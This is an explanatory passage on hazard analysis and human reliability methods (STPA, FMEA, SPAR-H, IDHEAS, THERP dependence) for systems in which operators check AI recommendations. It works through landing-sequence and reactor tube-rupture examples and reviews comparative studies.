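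The analyst then marks every point where information passes from one loop to the other. In the landing example, the AI shares its data with the controller, the controller sees the recommended sequence, and the controller's decision goes back to the AI. The analyst checks each exchange against two taxonomies.

One taxonomy compares how people use the AI with how its designer intended it to be used. In proper use, the controller weighs the AI's recommendation against their own plan. Misuse is accepting the recommendation without understanding it, and disuse is ignoring it even when it is good. In the human-factors research that made these terms standard, the last category, abuse, is a mistake by designers or managers, such as halving the number of controllers on duty because the AI is there.

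The other taxonomy consists of six questions about the AI's output. The table lists them in the recommended order and pairs each with a failure it might reveal.

| Property | Question | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is the output acceptable? | The AI handles ordinary delays well but emergencies badly, and its average score hides this |
| Bias | Do the unacceptable outputs have a pattern? | Small aircraft regularly wait longer than they should |
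| Variability | Does the same input always give the same output? | Two controllers with identical traffic see different sequences |
| Stability | Can a small change in the input change the output a lot? | A few seconds' difference in an arrival time reverses the order |
| Uncertainty | Does the AI take account of doubtful data and report its own confidence? | A guess looks the same on the screen as a well-founded recommendation |
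| Robustness | Does performance decline gradually in unusual conditions? | High winds cause many abandoned landings, and the sequences stop making sense |

Larwood and colleagues trace one failure in detail, a recommendation that the controller can't understand. The controller still has to choose a sequence. If they fall back on their own plan, the AI has only wasted their time. If this happens often enough, they may stop reading the recommendations, which is disuse. Or they may accept the sequence without understanding it, which is misuse. Larwood and colleagues identify two possible causes of the failure: conditions at the edge of what the AI can handle, and small changes in the data that keep reshuffling the sequence.

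The same failure can lead to opposite mistakes, so fixing one may make the other more likely. Training controllers to trust the AI more would reduce disuse but increase misuse, so Larwood and colleagues suggest training them to judge when to trust it. They also suggest watching for unusual patterns in how often controllers accept the AI's advice, and warning controllers when the AI approaches its limits, although those limits may be hard for the system to detect.

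Designers can also make the sequence steadier by having the system change it only when a new one is clearly better. But this might keep an old sequence on the screen for some time after a pilot declares an emergency, so the analyst has to trace the effects of the fix as well as those of the failure.

Nobody has yet shown that analysts find more failures with this method than without it. Larwood and colleagues offer it as an addition to ordinary human-factors and safety work, and say that their lists are not exhaustive. But it does direct analysts to the exchanges between person and machine, which tests of the controller or the AI alone leave out.

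### Unsafe control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the harm and works back to its causes. Nancy Leveson developed it from the idea that accidents result from inadequate control, which can occur even when every component works as designed. The *STPA Handbook* divides the analysis into four steps, which the landing example illustrates.

The analyst begins with the losses to prevent, such as deaths, injuries and damaged aircraft, and the hazards that could lead to them. Two examples of hazards are aircraft flying closer together than the minimum separation and an aircraft in flight having too little fuel for another failed approach. The Birmingham flight came at least close to the second hazard, and nobody was hurt. As AeroInside notes, the crew would have had fewer options if they had met windshear again on the second approach.

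The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who directs whom and what information comes back. Airport managers set the controllers' procedures and staffing. The controller instructs the pilots and uses radar and radio to learn what they are doing. The AI sends recommendations to the controller, who accepts or rejects them. Every person or program that gives commands has a process model, its picture of what it is trying to control. Thomas (2013) notes in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* that accidents often occur when this picture is wrong.

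In the third step, the analyst takes each command and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the controller's instruction that the emergency aircraft should land next, these might be:

| Form | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary command is missing | The controller leaves the aircraft in its ordinary place in the queue | Too little fuel |
| The command is unsafe in the circumstances | The controller moves the aircraft ahead of another that is already too close to the runway | Too little separation |
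| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The controller gives the aircraft priority only after sending it on a long detour | Too little fuel |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The controller returns the aircraft to the ordinary queue after a second abandoned landing | Too little fuel |

The final step is to look for scenarios that could cause each unsafe action. Suppose the AI receives radar positions and flight plans but not radio calls, and the pilot declares the emergency by radio. The AI leaves the aircraft in its ordinary place in the sequence. The controller, who heard the call, sees a new sequence appear a moment later and assumes that it takes the emergency into account. They accept it, so the aircraft has to wait.

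In this scenario, the radio, the radar and the display all work, and the AI produces the right sequence for the information it has. The cause is a missing connection combined with the controller's mistaken belief about what data the AI receives. An accuracy test of the AI would not reveal this problem if the test cases came from the same radar and flight-plan data.

One remedy is for controllers to enter emergencies into the AI, which would then mark the affected aircraft on the screen. But this gives controllers another task when they are already busy handling an emergency. The entry is also a new command that could be missing, wrong or late, so the analyst has to go through the four forms again for that command.

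### Looking at each component

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works from the parts of a system up to the whole. The analyst divides the system into components, writes down what each one is for, and lists the ways it could fail, with the causes and effects of each failure. The analyst then scores the failures so that engineers know which to deal with first.

In the landing example, the components include the radar feed, the AI, the display and the radio. An analyst using FMEA could easily miss the scenario with the unreported fuel emergency, because the worksheet lists ways components can fail, and no component fails in that scenario. A careful analyst might notice that the AI has no information about fuel, but the worksheet doesn't require that check.

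Going through every component can reveal faults that an analyst working from commands might overlook. For example, the display might freeze and keep showing an old sequence, the clock in the radar feed might drift, or the AI's software might restart whenever traffic is heaviest. STPA can treat such faults as causes of missing or late information, but only if the analyst thinks of them or has put the component in the control structure.

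Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, compared the two methods on a system that warns a driver of a likely collision and brakes automatically if the driver does not respond. They found 21 hazards with FMEA and 22 with STPA. By their count, 13 hazards were common to both methods, 8 came only from FMEA and 9 only from STPA. The overlap falls to 11 if two broad STPA hazards, each matching two FMEA hazards, are counted only once.

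The differences matter for hybrid systems. Only STPA found false signals that would make the car brake for no reason, which fits the method, since it checks for commands given at the wrong time. Failures in switching between automatic and manual braking, a kind of handover, appeared only in the FMEA, where they had some of the highest risk scores.

The researchers classed none of the hazards from either analysis as human error. They suggest that the system may involve too little human input, but it depends on a driver noticing and reacting to a warning. In the STPA, they rated a missing warning as negligible because the automatic brakes would take over if everything else worked. Neither analysis covered a driver who pays less attention because the car usually gives a warning.

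The comparison can't separate the effect of the methods from that of the people who used them. A researcher with long industrial experience carried out the FMEA, while another with at most five years' experience in the field had carried out the STPA for an earlier study. Some hazards may appear on only one list because only one of the researchers happened to think of them.

### Random faults and design faults

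A common objection to FMEA is that it suits hardware but not AI. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) extends the objection to fault trees, which start from an accident and work back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Hardware parts fail at random, at rates engineers can measure, whereas software failures are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause in the design and continue until someone changes the design. Machine learning makes the problem worse because developers design how a model learns but not what it learns. Khlaaf also objects that FMEA looks at individual components and misses failures that emerge from the system as a whole.

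The objection is right about duplicate components. If the landing AI has a design fault, an identical copy with the same data will fail in the same cases, so adding one gives no protection against that fault. Using a person as the second check may also help less than expected, because some cases are hard for both the person and the AI.

However, an analyst can list failure modes without assuming that they are random. For example, the analyst can write "gives a bad sequence in high winds" without knowing how often it happens or whether the cause is a worn part or a gap in the training data. In the collision-avoidance study, Sulaman and colleagues attributed most of the failures in their FMEA to software faults, and reported that the FMEA identified as many software hazards as STPA did. Khlaaf also accepts FMEA as part of a broader analysis that covers the whole system's behaviour.

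Design faults can have failure rates too, but those rates depend on the demand profile. If the landing AI always fails in high winds, it will fail more often at a windy airport than at a sheltered one.

Khlaaf proposes defining the conditions in which the AI should work properly, then assessing its risks within them. For the landing AI, these conditions might cover the weather, the amount of traffic and the runway layout. Her scheme also covers the people involved, because a vague mention of a "human in the loop" can hide the risks of that person's tasks. Larwood and colleagues use operating limits in a similar way, but warn that checking whether the limits are right remains an open research problem.

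### Tasks and everyday variation

STPA and FMEA can both include human mistakes, but neither gives much detail about the steps of a person's work. In the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA), the analyst breaks a task into steps and considers five types of error at each: errors of action, checking, retrieving information, communicating it and selecting between options. For example, an air traffic controller might check the wrong aircraft because two call signs sound alike, or select the right sequence but give one of the instructions to the wrong pilot.

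*AI Agents and Human Performance*, from the human-error consultancy Human Reliability, extends SHERPA to hybrid systems. It puts the AI's steps in the same task list as the person's, so the analyst can see where each depends on the other. It also adds failures of interaction, such as the person being unable to take over from the AI or not knowing what it is doing.

The task list has to describe what people really do. Researchers studying intensive care units, for example, found that nurses sometimes gave urgent medication without a prescription when no doctor was available. This broke the hospital's rules, but experienced nurses sometimes judged it safer than waiting. The researchers thought of a system that would let a nurse record the drug and alert a doctor at once, but the nurses said this could not go into the design because managers would ban the practice if they learned of it. An analyst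 who relied on the written rules would have missed both the practice and the danger of an AI that blocked it.

SHERPA fits best for tasks with a fairly predictable order, such as starting up a chemical plant or responding to a particular alarm. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is better suited to work that people continually adjust. The analyst describes the functions the system must perform and links them by the inputs, preconditions, resources, time and control that each one needs. The analyst then looks for ways ordinary variations could combine to cause harm, even if nobody makes an identifiable error.

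On a busy day, for instance, the controller might speak a little faster than usual, a pilot might take slightly longer to reply, and the AI might update its sequence on schedule. Each of these is normal, but together they could leave the controller giving instructions from a sequence that the AI has just replaced.

Researchers know little about how well FRAM works. In *Assessing the reliability and validity of an FRAM model*, Grabbe, Arifagic and Bengler (2022) reported that nobody had formally tested whether different analysts get consistent results with it or whether those results are correct. They assessed both using a model of a driver overtaking another car.

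### Hazards that begin in development

The landing AI could be dangerous because of how it was developed. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts STPA to cover the development of AI as well as its use, and tests the method on a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin controller and image generators that artists use for storyboards.

They drew separate control structures for stages such as collecting data, building the model and using it. The people who built a model often had no way to exchange information with the people who had collected its data. In the landing example, the developers might train the AI on flight records without knowing that someone had removed the diverted flights. The AI would then not have been trained on the kind of emergency that occurred at Birmingham.

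Rismani and colleagues sort unsafe control actions into three groups: malfunctions, poor design decisions or misuse, and communication failures between teams. They also define loss more broadly. The losses they list for the sepsis system include a baby's death or injury, wasted time, damage to a doctor's reputation and the disclosure of private medical data.

The AI's place in the control structure can change too. Rismani and colleagues point out that the sepsis system officially only advises doctors, but if a hospital requires them to follow its alerts, the system is effectively directing their work. The same would be true of the landing AI if managers disciplined controllers who rejected its recommendations. The analyst would then have to treat each recommendation as a command and consider the four ways it could be unsafe.

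The control structure can also go out of date. Developers may retrain or update the AI, and people may start using it for new purposes, faster than anyone revises the safeguards. Rismani and colleagues consider this a class of causes that ordinary STPA tends to miss, because analysts usually apply it to systems with fixed capabilities. A hazard analysis therefore needs repeating when the AI or its use changes.

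In one of Rismani and colleagues' examples of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the sepsis system could pass an accuracy test and still contribute to a wrong diagnosis because a doctor misunderstood an alert or trusted it too much. The lead author carried out the analyses, with reviews from the co-authors and other experts, and did not compare the results with those of another method. The case studies therefore show that STPA can work for AI, but not that it finds more than the alternatives. Rismani and colleagues also acknowledge that describing relationships as control and feedback leaves out much of what happens when people make decisions together.

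### Do some methods find more?

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared STPA, FMEA and fault trees. They divided 21 students into three groups and gave them three systems to analyse: train doors, anti-lock brakes and a system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft. Each group used a different method on each system to write safety requirements for its software.

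| Method | Average "recall" | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA did best, but "recall" is a misleading name for the first measure. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided the number of requirements each method produced by the total from all the methods. The three figures add up to 100% before rounding, so they show each method's share of the combined output. A group could raise its score by splitting one requirement into two. Recall would normally mean the share of all the necessary requirements that a group found, which couldn't be calculated because nobody knew how many there were.

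Time may also explain part of the difference. STPA's share of the output was 36% larger than FMEA's, but the groups spent 23% longer on STPA. They used nearly all of the two hours available, so they might have found more with extra time. The comparison rests on nine group reports by people with little experience of safety analysis, and none of the tasks focused on how a person and an AI work together.

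A comparison from mining is closer to hybrid systems. In *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues compared four methods in three one-day workshops in 2021, each attended by eight or nine people from the industry. The workshops covered driverless trucks, automated underground mining and a remotely controlled coal plant. The methods were STPA, a version of FMEA, a general discussion of hazards, and SAfER, which examines the different ways people might make a decision, such as following a procedure, copying a colleague or guessing.

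The four methods produced similar information. Participants found FMEA hard to apply to interactions between people and machines, but liked how STPA's diagrams showed those interactions. On a five-point scale, their average ratings for effectiveness ranged only from 3.70 for FMEA to 3.96 for SAfER, although no workshop completed its SAfER analysis. Participants used the methods in the same order each day, so the later methods could benefit from earlier discussion.

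Hassall and colleagues concluded that no single method was enough. They proposed starting with an STPA diagram, using it to list failures in an FMEA worksheet, and then applying a revised form of SAfER to people's decisions. They did not test this combination, but it seems sensible for the landing example, where the missing fuel information, a frozen display and a controller who copies yesterday's solution would probably turn up in different parts of the analysis.

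### From a list to an estimate

All these methods produce lists of possible failures. An analyst may find ten ways for the 787 to wait too long and two ways for aircraft to come too close together, but this does not make the fuel hazard five times as likely, because one frequent cause can add more to a hazard's likelihood than nine rare ones.

FMEA scores are poorer estimates of risk than they appear to be. In the version that Sulaman and colleagues used, the analyst rates severity, probability and difficulty of detection from 1 to 5 and multiplies the three ratings. A probability of 0.01% scores 1 and a probability of 50% scores 5, so one failure can be 5,000 times as likely as another that is equally severe and equally hard to detect, but score only five times as high. The scores may help engineers decide what to examine first, but they are not probabilities. To calculate probabilities,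 analysts need estimates for the individual failures and a way to combine them, such as an event tree.

The estimates will also be too low if the list leaves out an important scenario. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for causal scenarios, partly so that reviewers can find gaps. Reviewers can use it to see whether an analyst has skipped part of the control structure, but not to confirm that the control structure itself is complete.

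*Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* tested Net-HARMS, a method for finding risks across a whole work system, by comparing participants' lists of risks with an expert list prepared by two of the researchers. Individual participants did poorly, but their combined lists matched the expert list significantly better. This is a good reason not to rely on one analyst, although the experts may also have missed some risks.

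Analysts could also estimate how many hazards they have missed by comparing independent lists. Ecologists count fish this way, by marking and releasing one catch and then checking what share of the next catch has marks. In the collision-avoidance study, FMEA found 13 of the 22 STPA hazards, or 59%. If it found the same share of all hazards, its 21 hazards would imply a total of about 36. The two lists contained 30 different hazards, so about 6 would be missing. With the stricter count of 11 shared hazards, the total would be 38, and 8 would be missing.

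These figures are probably too low, because hazards that are obvious to everyone increase the overlap between the lists and make them seem more complete than they are. The calculation also cannot detect when both lists omit an entire category, as they did with human error in the collision-avoidance study.

A harder test would use systems that have already had accidents. Researchers could give several teams the design documents from before an accident, conceal what happened, and check whether the teams' lists included the sequence of events. They would also need to record the length of each list, because a team that listed thousands of vague possibilities would probably include the right one. The Birmingham emergency cannot serve as this test for the landing example, because Larwood and colleagues knew about it when they designed the example.

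## Estimating human error with reliability analysis

Once analysts have found a possible mistake, they can use human reliability analysis (HRA) to estimate how likely it is. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote or sponsored several of the best-known methods. These methods were designed for people who work with valves, gauges and written procedures. An operator who checks an AI's diagnosis does a different job, so the methods' error estimates may not apply.

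A burst tube in a steam generator is a good test case. In many reactors, radioactive water flows through thousands of thin tubes and heats the clean water around them. If a tube bursts, radioactive water leaks into the clean water, and the crew has to find and isolate the leaking generator. Suppose an AI diagnoses faults from the plant's signals, and the operator has to check its diagnosis against the instruments. Suppose also that a tube bursts and the AI wrongly reports a broken steam pipe.

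The analyst first defines a human failure event, specifying what the person has to achieve and by when. Here it might be "given a wrong AI diagnosis, the operator fails to identify the leaking generator within 15 minutes". The analyst then breaks the task into steps, takes a base probability of failure, and adjusts it for conditions such as stress and training. If an earlier failure makes this one more likely, the analyst raises the probability. The analyst should also report how uncertain the result is.

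Choosing the base probability already requires a judgement about the type of task. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's 1983 handbook for the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) gives values for people who check other people's work. A checker doing a routine check misses an error 10% of the time with written materials and 20% of the time without them. A checker who takes an active part, for example by making their own measurements, misses an error 1% of the time. By analogy, an operator who just reads the AI's explanation and accepts it would miss about 10% of errors, and one who reads the radiation monitors first would miss about 1%. However, the handbook's values describe people checking colleagues' work, and nobody has shown that they also apply to people checking an AI.

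### A worked example in SPAR-H

SPAR-H, the NRC's multiplier method, is simple enough to work through by hand. In the NRC's step-by-step guide, the analyst classifies the task as diagnosis, action or both, rates the conditions, calculates the failure probability, accounts for dependence and applies a minimum value. The method's 2005 manual sets the base failure probability at 1% for diagnosis and 0.1% for action. The analyst multiplies the base by a number for each of eight conditions: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the human-machine interface, fitness for duty, and work processes.

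Checking the AI is a diagnosis task, so the base error rate is 1%. High stress and moderate complexity each double it. If everything else is ordinary, the operator fails 0.01 × 2 × 2 = 4% of the time.

That leaves the question of where the AI goes. Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that SPAR-H already counts the adequacy of software under the human-machine interface. They also suggest counting AI under complexity or training. The interface rating has the widest range of effects:

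| Rating of the AI's display | Multiplier | Operator fails to correct the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.5 | 2% |
| Nominal | 1 | 4% |
| Poor | 10 | 29% |
| Missing or misleading | 50 | 67% |

The last two rows need a correction, because plain multiplication would give a misleading display a "probability" of 200%. When three or more conditions are worse than normal, SPAR-H uses

$$P = \frac{p_0 M}{p_0(M-1)+1}$$

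where $p_0$ is the base probability and $M$ is the product of the multipliers. The formula keeps the answer below 1.

The analyst has to rate conditions as they would be when the AI has failed, because the failure event concerns those cases. This is easy to forget, since most experience with a product comes from the times when it works. An analyst who tried out the AI on an ordinary day would probably rate its display as good, because it is clear, fast and usually right. When the AI is wrong, the same display is misleading. Both ratings are defensible for the same software, but changing the rating from good to misleading raises the estimate from 2% to 67%.

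The stated uncertainty is also very wide. The SPAR-H manual recommends a beta distribution, and the calculation sets only its mean. For a mean of 4%, the middle 90% of the distribution runs from about 0.02% to 15%. A risk model that includes only the 4% omits most of what the analyst reported.

### Cognitive functions and misleading contexts

The NRC's newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, describes how people fail in more detail. Its 2022 manual divides the mental work of a task into five functions: detection, understanding, decision-making, action execution and coordination between teams. Twenty factors influence how likely each function is to fail, including staffing, procedures, the interface and how transparent the plant's systems are to the people running them.

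In the burst tube example, the operator might fail to notice the radiation alarm, which is a failure of detection. They might notice it but explain it away to fit the AI's diagnosis, which is a failure of understanding. Or they might suspect the AI is wrong and still follow its recommended procedure, which is a failure of decision-making. SPAR-H combines all three into one diagnosis probability. The distinction matters to designers because a louder alarm would help only with the failure of detection.

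The method then adds a chance of running out of time:

$$P = 1-(1-P_c)(1-P_t)$$

$P_c$ is the probability of a cognitive failure when there is enough time, and $P_t$ is the probability that the task takes longer than the time available. As an invented example, suppose detection fails 1% of the time, understanding 3% and decision-making 2%, so that $P_c$ is 5.9%. If the task time is normally distributed with a mean of 10 minutes and a standard deviation of 3 minutes, the task exceeds the 15-minute limit 4.8% of the time. The total probability of failure is then 10.4%, compared with 5.9% if $P_t$ is ignored.

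If a manager requires a more careful check of the AI that adds two minutes, the work exceeds the time limit 15.9% of the time. Even if the check eliminated every cognitive failure, the operator would fail more often than before. The same check would be an improvement with a generous time limit, so whether operators should check the AI more carefully depends on how much time the accident allows as well as on the AI.

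IDHEAS-ECA is less clear about where the relationship between the operator and the AI fits. *Report 5*, an online summary that applies three HRA methods to AI-assisted reactor operation, prefers IDHEAS-ECA partly because its "teamwork" function could extend to teams of people and AI. But that function, the fifth in the NRC's method, covers only coordination between separate teams, such as the control room and workers out in the plant. Checking a colleague's work within one team belongs to the other four functions, and checking an AI's work presumably does too.

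In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) had Claude Opus 4.1 write an IDHEAS-ECA analysis of a burst tube, and it made the same substitution. Two experts who had worked on the method found the reactor knowledge sound, but the model had skipped the narrative and the task analysis, split up actions that analysts normally treat together, and mixed in terms from other methods. They also corrected its use of "positive" influences. In IDHEAS-ECA a factor either has no effect or makes failure more likely, so an excellent AI display would not lower the estimated error probability, whereas in SPAR-H it would halve it. Newer models may well do better, and a checklist could catch most of the faults because they concerned procedure.

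ATHEANA, another NRC method, is designed to find situations in which a competent person would probably do the wrong thing. Its analysts call these error-forcing contexts. They start with the accident as people expect it to unfold, then look for departures from it that would mislead the crew. Experts estimate how often each context occurs and how often people would fail in it:

$$P(\text{error}) = \sum_c P(c)\,P(\text{error}\mid c)$$

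*Report 5* identifies a new type of context that arises with AI, in which the AI's recommendation makes the wrong action look right. A faulty sensor could cause this. Suppose that in 1% of accidents a radiation monitor reads too low, and that both the AI and the operator rely on it. The operator fails to find the leak 50% of the time when the monitor is faulty and 1% of the time otherwise. Overall the operator fails 1.5% of the time, and a third of those failures come from the 1% of accidents with a faulty monitor. An analyst who considered only the standard accident would estimate the failure rate at 1%, an error that seems minor for the operator alone but becomes serious when the calculation includes the AI's failures.

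### When one failure makes another more likely

THERP allows for dependence between successive human failures by having the analyst choose one of five levels. If $N$ is the probability that the second person fails when nothing has gone wrong before, the formulas give the probability that they fail after the first failure:

| Dependence | Formula | Result when $N$ is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $N$ | 1% |
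| Low | $(1+19N)/20$ | 6% |
| Moderate | $(1+6N)/7$ | 15% |
| High | $(1+N)/2$ | 50% |
| Complete | $1$ | 100% |

All five formulas have the form $N + d(1-N)$, with $d$ equal to 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. In a share $d$ of cases, the second failure follows automatically from the first. In the rest, the second person has their usual chance $N$ of failing.

At high dependence, better training does little to prevent operator failures after an AI failure. An operator who fails 1% of the time alone fails 50.5% of the time after the AI fails. Better training might cut the 1% to 0.1%, but the 50.5% would fall only to 50.05%. To lower it substantially, designers have to reduce the dependence itself, for example by giving the operator a source of information that the AI doesn't use.

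*Dynamic Approach to Dependency Analysis in Human Reliability Analysis* (Ahn, Heo and colleagues) notes that most dependence methods derive from THERP and that choosing the level of dependence involves subjective expert judgement. SPAR-H uses a table to try to reduce this subjectivity. The table rates dependence as complete if the same crew performs both tasks close together in time and in the same place, and as moderate if a different crew performs the second task close in time to the first.

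The table has no row for an AI. If the analyst treats the AI as a member of the operator's crew, dependence is complete and the operator's check is worthless, but if the AI is treated as a different crew, the check fails about 15% of the time. Neither choice seems obviously wrong, and the difference between the two results is larger than most of the effects analysts spend their time on.

### Which level fits a person checking an AI?

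The clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues collected allow a rough answer for medicine. For each task, the clinicians' error rate before they saw the AI's answer can stand in for $N$. The share of the AI's errors that they left wrong is the conditional failure rate. Solving THERP's formula for $d$ gives:

| Task | Clinicians wrong before advice | Final answer wrong when AI wrong | Implied $d$ |
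|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal X-rays | 21% | 14% | −0.09 |
| Knee MRI | 24% | 34% | 0.13 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 17% | 37% | 0.24 |
| Bleeding | 27% | 51% | 0.33 |
| Colorectal lesions | 23% | 58% | 0.45 |
| Small-bowel lesions | 22% | 61% | 0.50 |
| Heart tracings | 41% | 71% | 0.51 |

Knee MRI is close to THERP's moderate dependence level, and the last three tasks are close to its high level. For spinal X-rays, the clinicians did better on the cases the AI got wrong than they had done overall before seeing its advice. No THERP level allows for this, but that study used only 12 images.

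These values of $d$ combine the effect of cases that are hard for both the clinician and the AI with the effect of clinicians giving up a right answer for a wrong one. They also come from doctors reading images, often with a simulated AI, whereas a reactor operator can rely on procedures and colleagues, so the exact numbers may not hold in a control room. Still, high dependence seems a more sensible starting assumption for a person checking an AI, and an analyst who assumes low or zero dependence should have a specific reason, such as separate instruments.

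An analyst can mistakenly count the AI's influence twice. If the analyst has already rated the AI's display as misleading, the 67% from SPAR-H includes the effect of the AI's wrong answer. Applying high dependence as well would raise it to 83%, even though the operator has no new reason to fail. The analyst can account for the AI's influence in either the conditions or the dependence, but has to keep track of which.

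### Giving reasons for the dependence

More recent methods require the analyst to explain why one failure leads to another. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021) describes three types of dependence. In consequential dependence, the first failure changes the situation, perhaps by using up time. In cognitive dependence, both tasks rely on the same information or understanding of events. In resource-sharing dependence, both need the same limited staff or equipment.

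The analyst first looks for a relationship between the two failures, such as a shared procedure, location or people. If there is none, the probability of the second failure doesn't change. If the first failure makes the second certain, that probability becomes 1. For cases in between, the analyst can do a quick screening, adding a low, medium or high value for each reason that applies, or a detailed analysis, recalculating the probability of the second failure under the changed conditions.

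In the quick version, Kichline and colleagues combine the values by probabilistic sum. For $N$ and $d$ this is $N + d(1-N)$, exactly the THERP form. The improvement is that $d$ now comes from specific statements, such as that the operator and the AI share a sensor. A reviewer can dispute that statement, and an engineer can install another sensor, but neither can do much with the bare statement that dependence is "high". The guidance is still open to revision, because a notice in the Federal Register (2025) invited public comments on it.

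IDHEAS-DEP covers only pairs of human failures, but its three types of dependency also apply fairly well to an AI's errors. A wrong diagnosis from the AI can waste the operator's time, lead them to believe a false explanation, or come from the same bad data they are about to read.

Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026), in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, calculate dependence from its causes. A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. If tasks A and B share a condition $Z$, a failure in A is evidence about $Z$, which changes the estimate for B:

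$$P(B\text{ fails}\mid A\text{ fails}) = \sum_z P(B\text{ fails}\mid z)\,P(z\mid A\text{ fails})$$

Suppose, in the example of the faulty radiation monitor, that the AI is wrong 90% of the time when the monitor is faulty and 1% of the time when it works. The monitor is faulty in only 1% of all accidents, but in 48% of those in which the AI is wrong. The operator's failure rate therefore rises from 1.5% over all accidents to 24% when the AI is wrong. That is between THERP's moderate and high levels of dependence, although the operator never looks at the AI's answer. Their errors covary because both rely on the same monitor.

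Cheng and colleagues treat the direct influence of one failure on the next separately, as dynamic dependence. If the AI's wrong answer makes the operator confused or rushed, the analyst updates the probability of those states and then recalculates the probability that the operator fails. A second monitor would help with the shared fault. To reduce the direct influence, the system could show the AI's answer only after the operator has committed to a diagnosis.

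The methods also differ in how they treat success. Kichline and colleagues say that current practice does not lower the probability of later failures after a successful action. In Cheng and colleagues' case study of a crew opening a valve by hand, following the procedure successfully does lower the probability of failing at the next step. Their treatment is mathematically sounder, because if failure is more likely than average after an earlier failure, it must be less likely than average after a success. In the monitor example, the operator fails 1.05% of the time when the AI is right. Ignoring the effect of success is cautious, and it changes little for rare failures.

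### Predictions against real crews

Researchers have tested HRA by comparing its predictions with what crews do in simulators. In the International HRA Empirical Study, which the NRC began publishing in 2009, 14 licensed crews worked through accidents in the Halden project's simulator. Thirteen teams of analysts received descriptions of the accidents and, without knowing the results, predicted how likely each failure was and what would cause it.

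One part of the study resembles the problem of an AI that gives operators wrong information. During a burst-tube accident, a relief valve stayed slightly open. All seven crews whose panel showed the valve as closed failed to deal with the leak within the five minutes allowed, while the other seven, whose panel showed it as open, all succeeded. The crews had similar training and faced almost the same accident, so the wrong indication accounts for the difference.

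The analysts' estimates for the same failure commonly differed by more than a factor of ten and tended to be too optimistic about the hardest tasks. Part of the spread came from differences between methods. A later study at an American plant's training simulator therefore had at least two teams use each of four methods, including SPAR-H and ATHEANA. Teams using the same method still disagreed, often because they had understood the crew's task differently before they calculated anything. In the burst-tube example, two analysts could both apply SPAR-H correctly and get estimates that differ by a factor of 30 because one considers the AI's display good and the other considers it misleading.

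These tests can show whether analysts recognise which tasks are hard and why, but they can't confirm small probabilities. If none of 14 crews fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The American study had only four crews, and if none of four fails, the rate could be as high as 53%. To show that a failure happens less than once in a thousand attempts, researchers would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

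Levine (2025), in *Expanding the Causal Logic Foundations of Human Reliability Analysis*, used the American study to evaluate a new set of Bayesian networks for gathering information, making decisions and taking action. She filled them with data from training simulators, expert knowledge and findings from psychology, and compared their outputs with the crews' results and the estimates from older methods. She also checked the decision-making network against operating experience from German nuclear plants. The comparison with real events is more valuable than one with SPAR-H, because some of the networks' numbers come from SPAR-H multipliers and agreement between the two would be partly circular.

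None of the crews in the two simulator studies had an AI adviser. *Report 5* says there were no data from nuclear evaluations of AI as of April 2026, and its own numbers are illustrations. A simulator test would not be hard to design. Researchers could give half the crews a wrong AI diagnosis and the other half no AI diagnosis, then have analysts predict the difference. Measuring the effect precisely would take many crews, but 14 would be enough to detect an effect similar in size to the valve indicator's.

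### When the AI changes the job

Skogstad and colleagues doubt that the usual kind of HRA can keep up with AI. They call it static because it describes one task under fixed conditions. They object partly because existing methods have no category for the task of checking an AI, and because the values for software and training predate such systems. Analysts could add a category fairly easily, but they would then need data for it.

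Changes in the AI are a harder problem. If the AI learns during use, an analysis of how people work with it will soon be out of date. A frozen model that the vendor replaces twice a year causes the same problem to a lesser degree. After a replacement, the operator may keep looking for errors where the old version made them.

The operator also changes over time. Skogstad and colleagues describe a gradual drift in which people trust the AI more, practise less and react more slowly, until they are officially in control but can no longer intervene. They add that such jobs are almost entirely boring, and that in the rare moments when operators should take control, they may not realize it.

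Automation can also add work. Skogstad and colleagues cite Chesley Sullenberger, the pilot who landed an airliner on the Hudson River, who complained that pilots had to reset several systems after a last-minute runway change, when a skilled pilot could have worked out the approach faster without the automation. Automation may also have slower effects on staffing and on the status of a profession. An analyst could learn about these effects from interviews but would struggle to turn them into multipliers.

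Skogstad and colleagues partly share Bye's optimism about existing methods. They think that many current methods suit ordinary supervisory work well, and that analysts are most likely to be too optimistic when people rarely act but must take over in an emergency. This distinction seems right, because analysts can correct their estimate using the record of an operator who checks an AI's diagnosis every day, but have almost no record for one who has to step in once in ten years.

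### Simulated crews

Since real crews are scarce and expensive, some researchers have tried to simulate them with language models. In *TEAM-SimHRA*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) had three copies of DeepSeek-V3.2 play members of the control-room crews at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. Each copy had a rank, a job and a description of how its character behaved under stress. In every round, the characters received a scripted update on the reactor and responded in order of rank. Another copy of the model then scored the conversation on measures such as how long the crew took to find the right diagnosis and how much it suppressed dissent.

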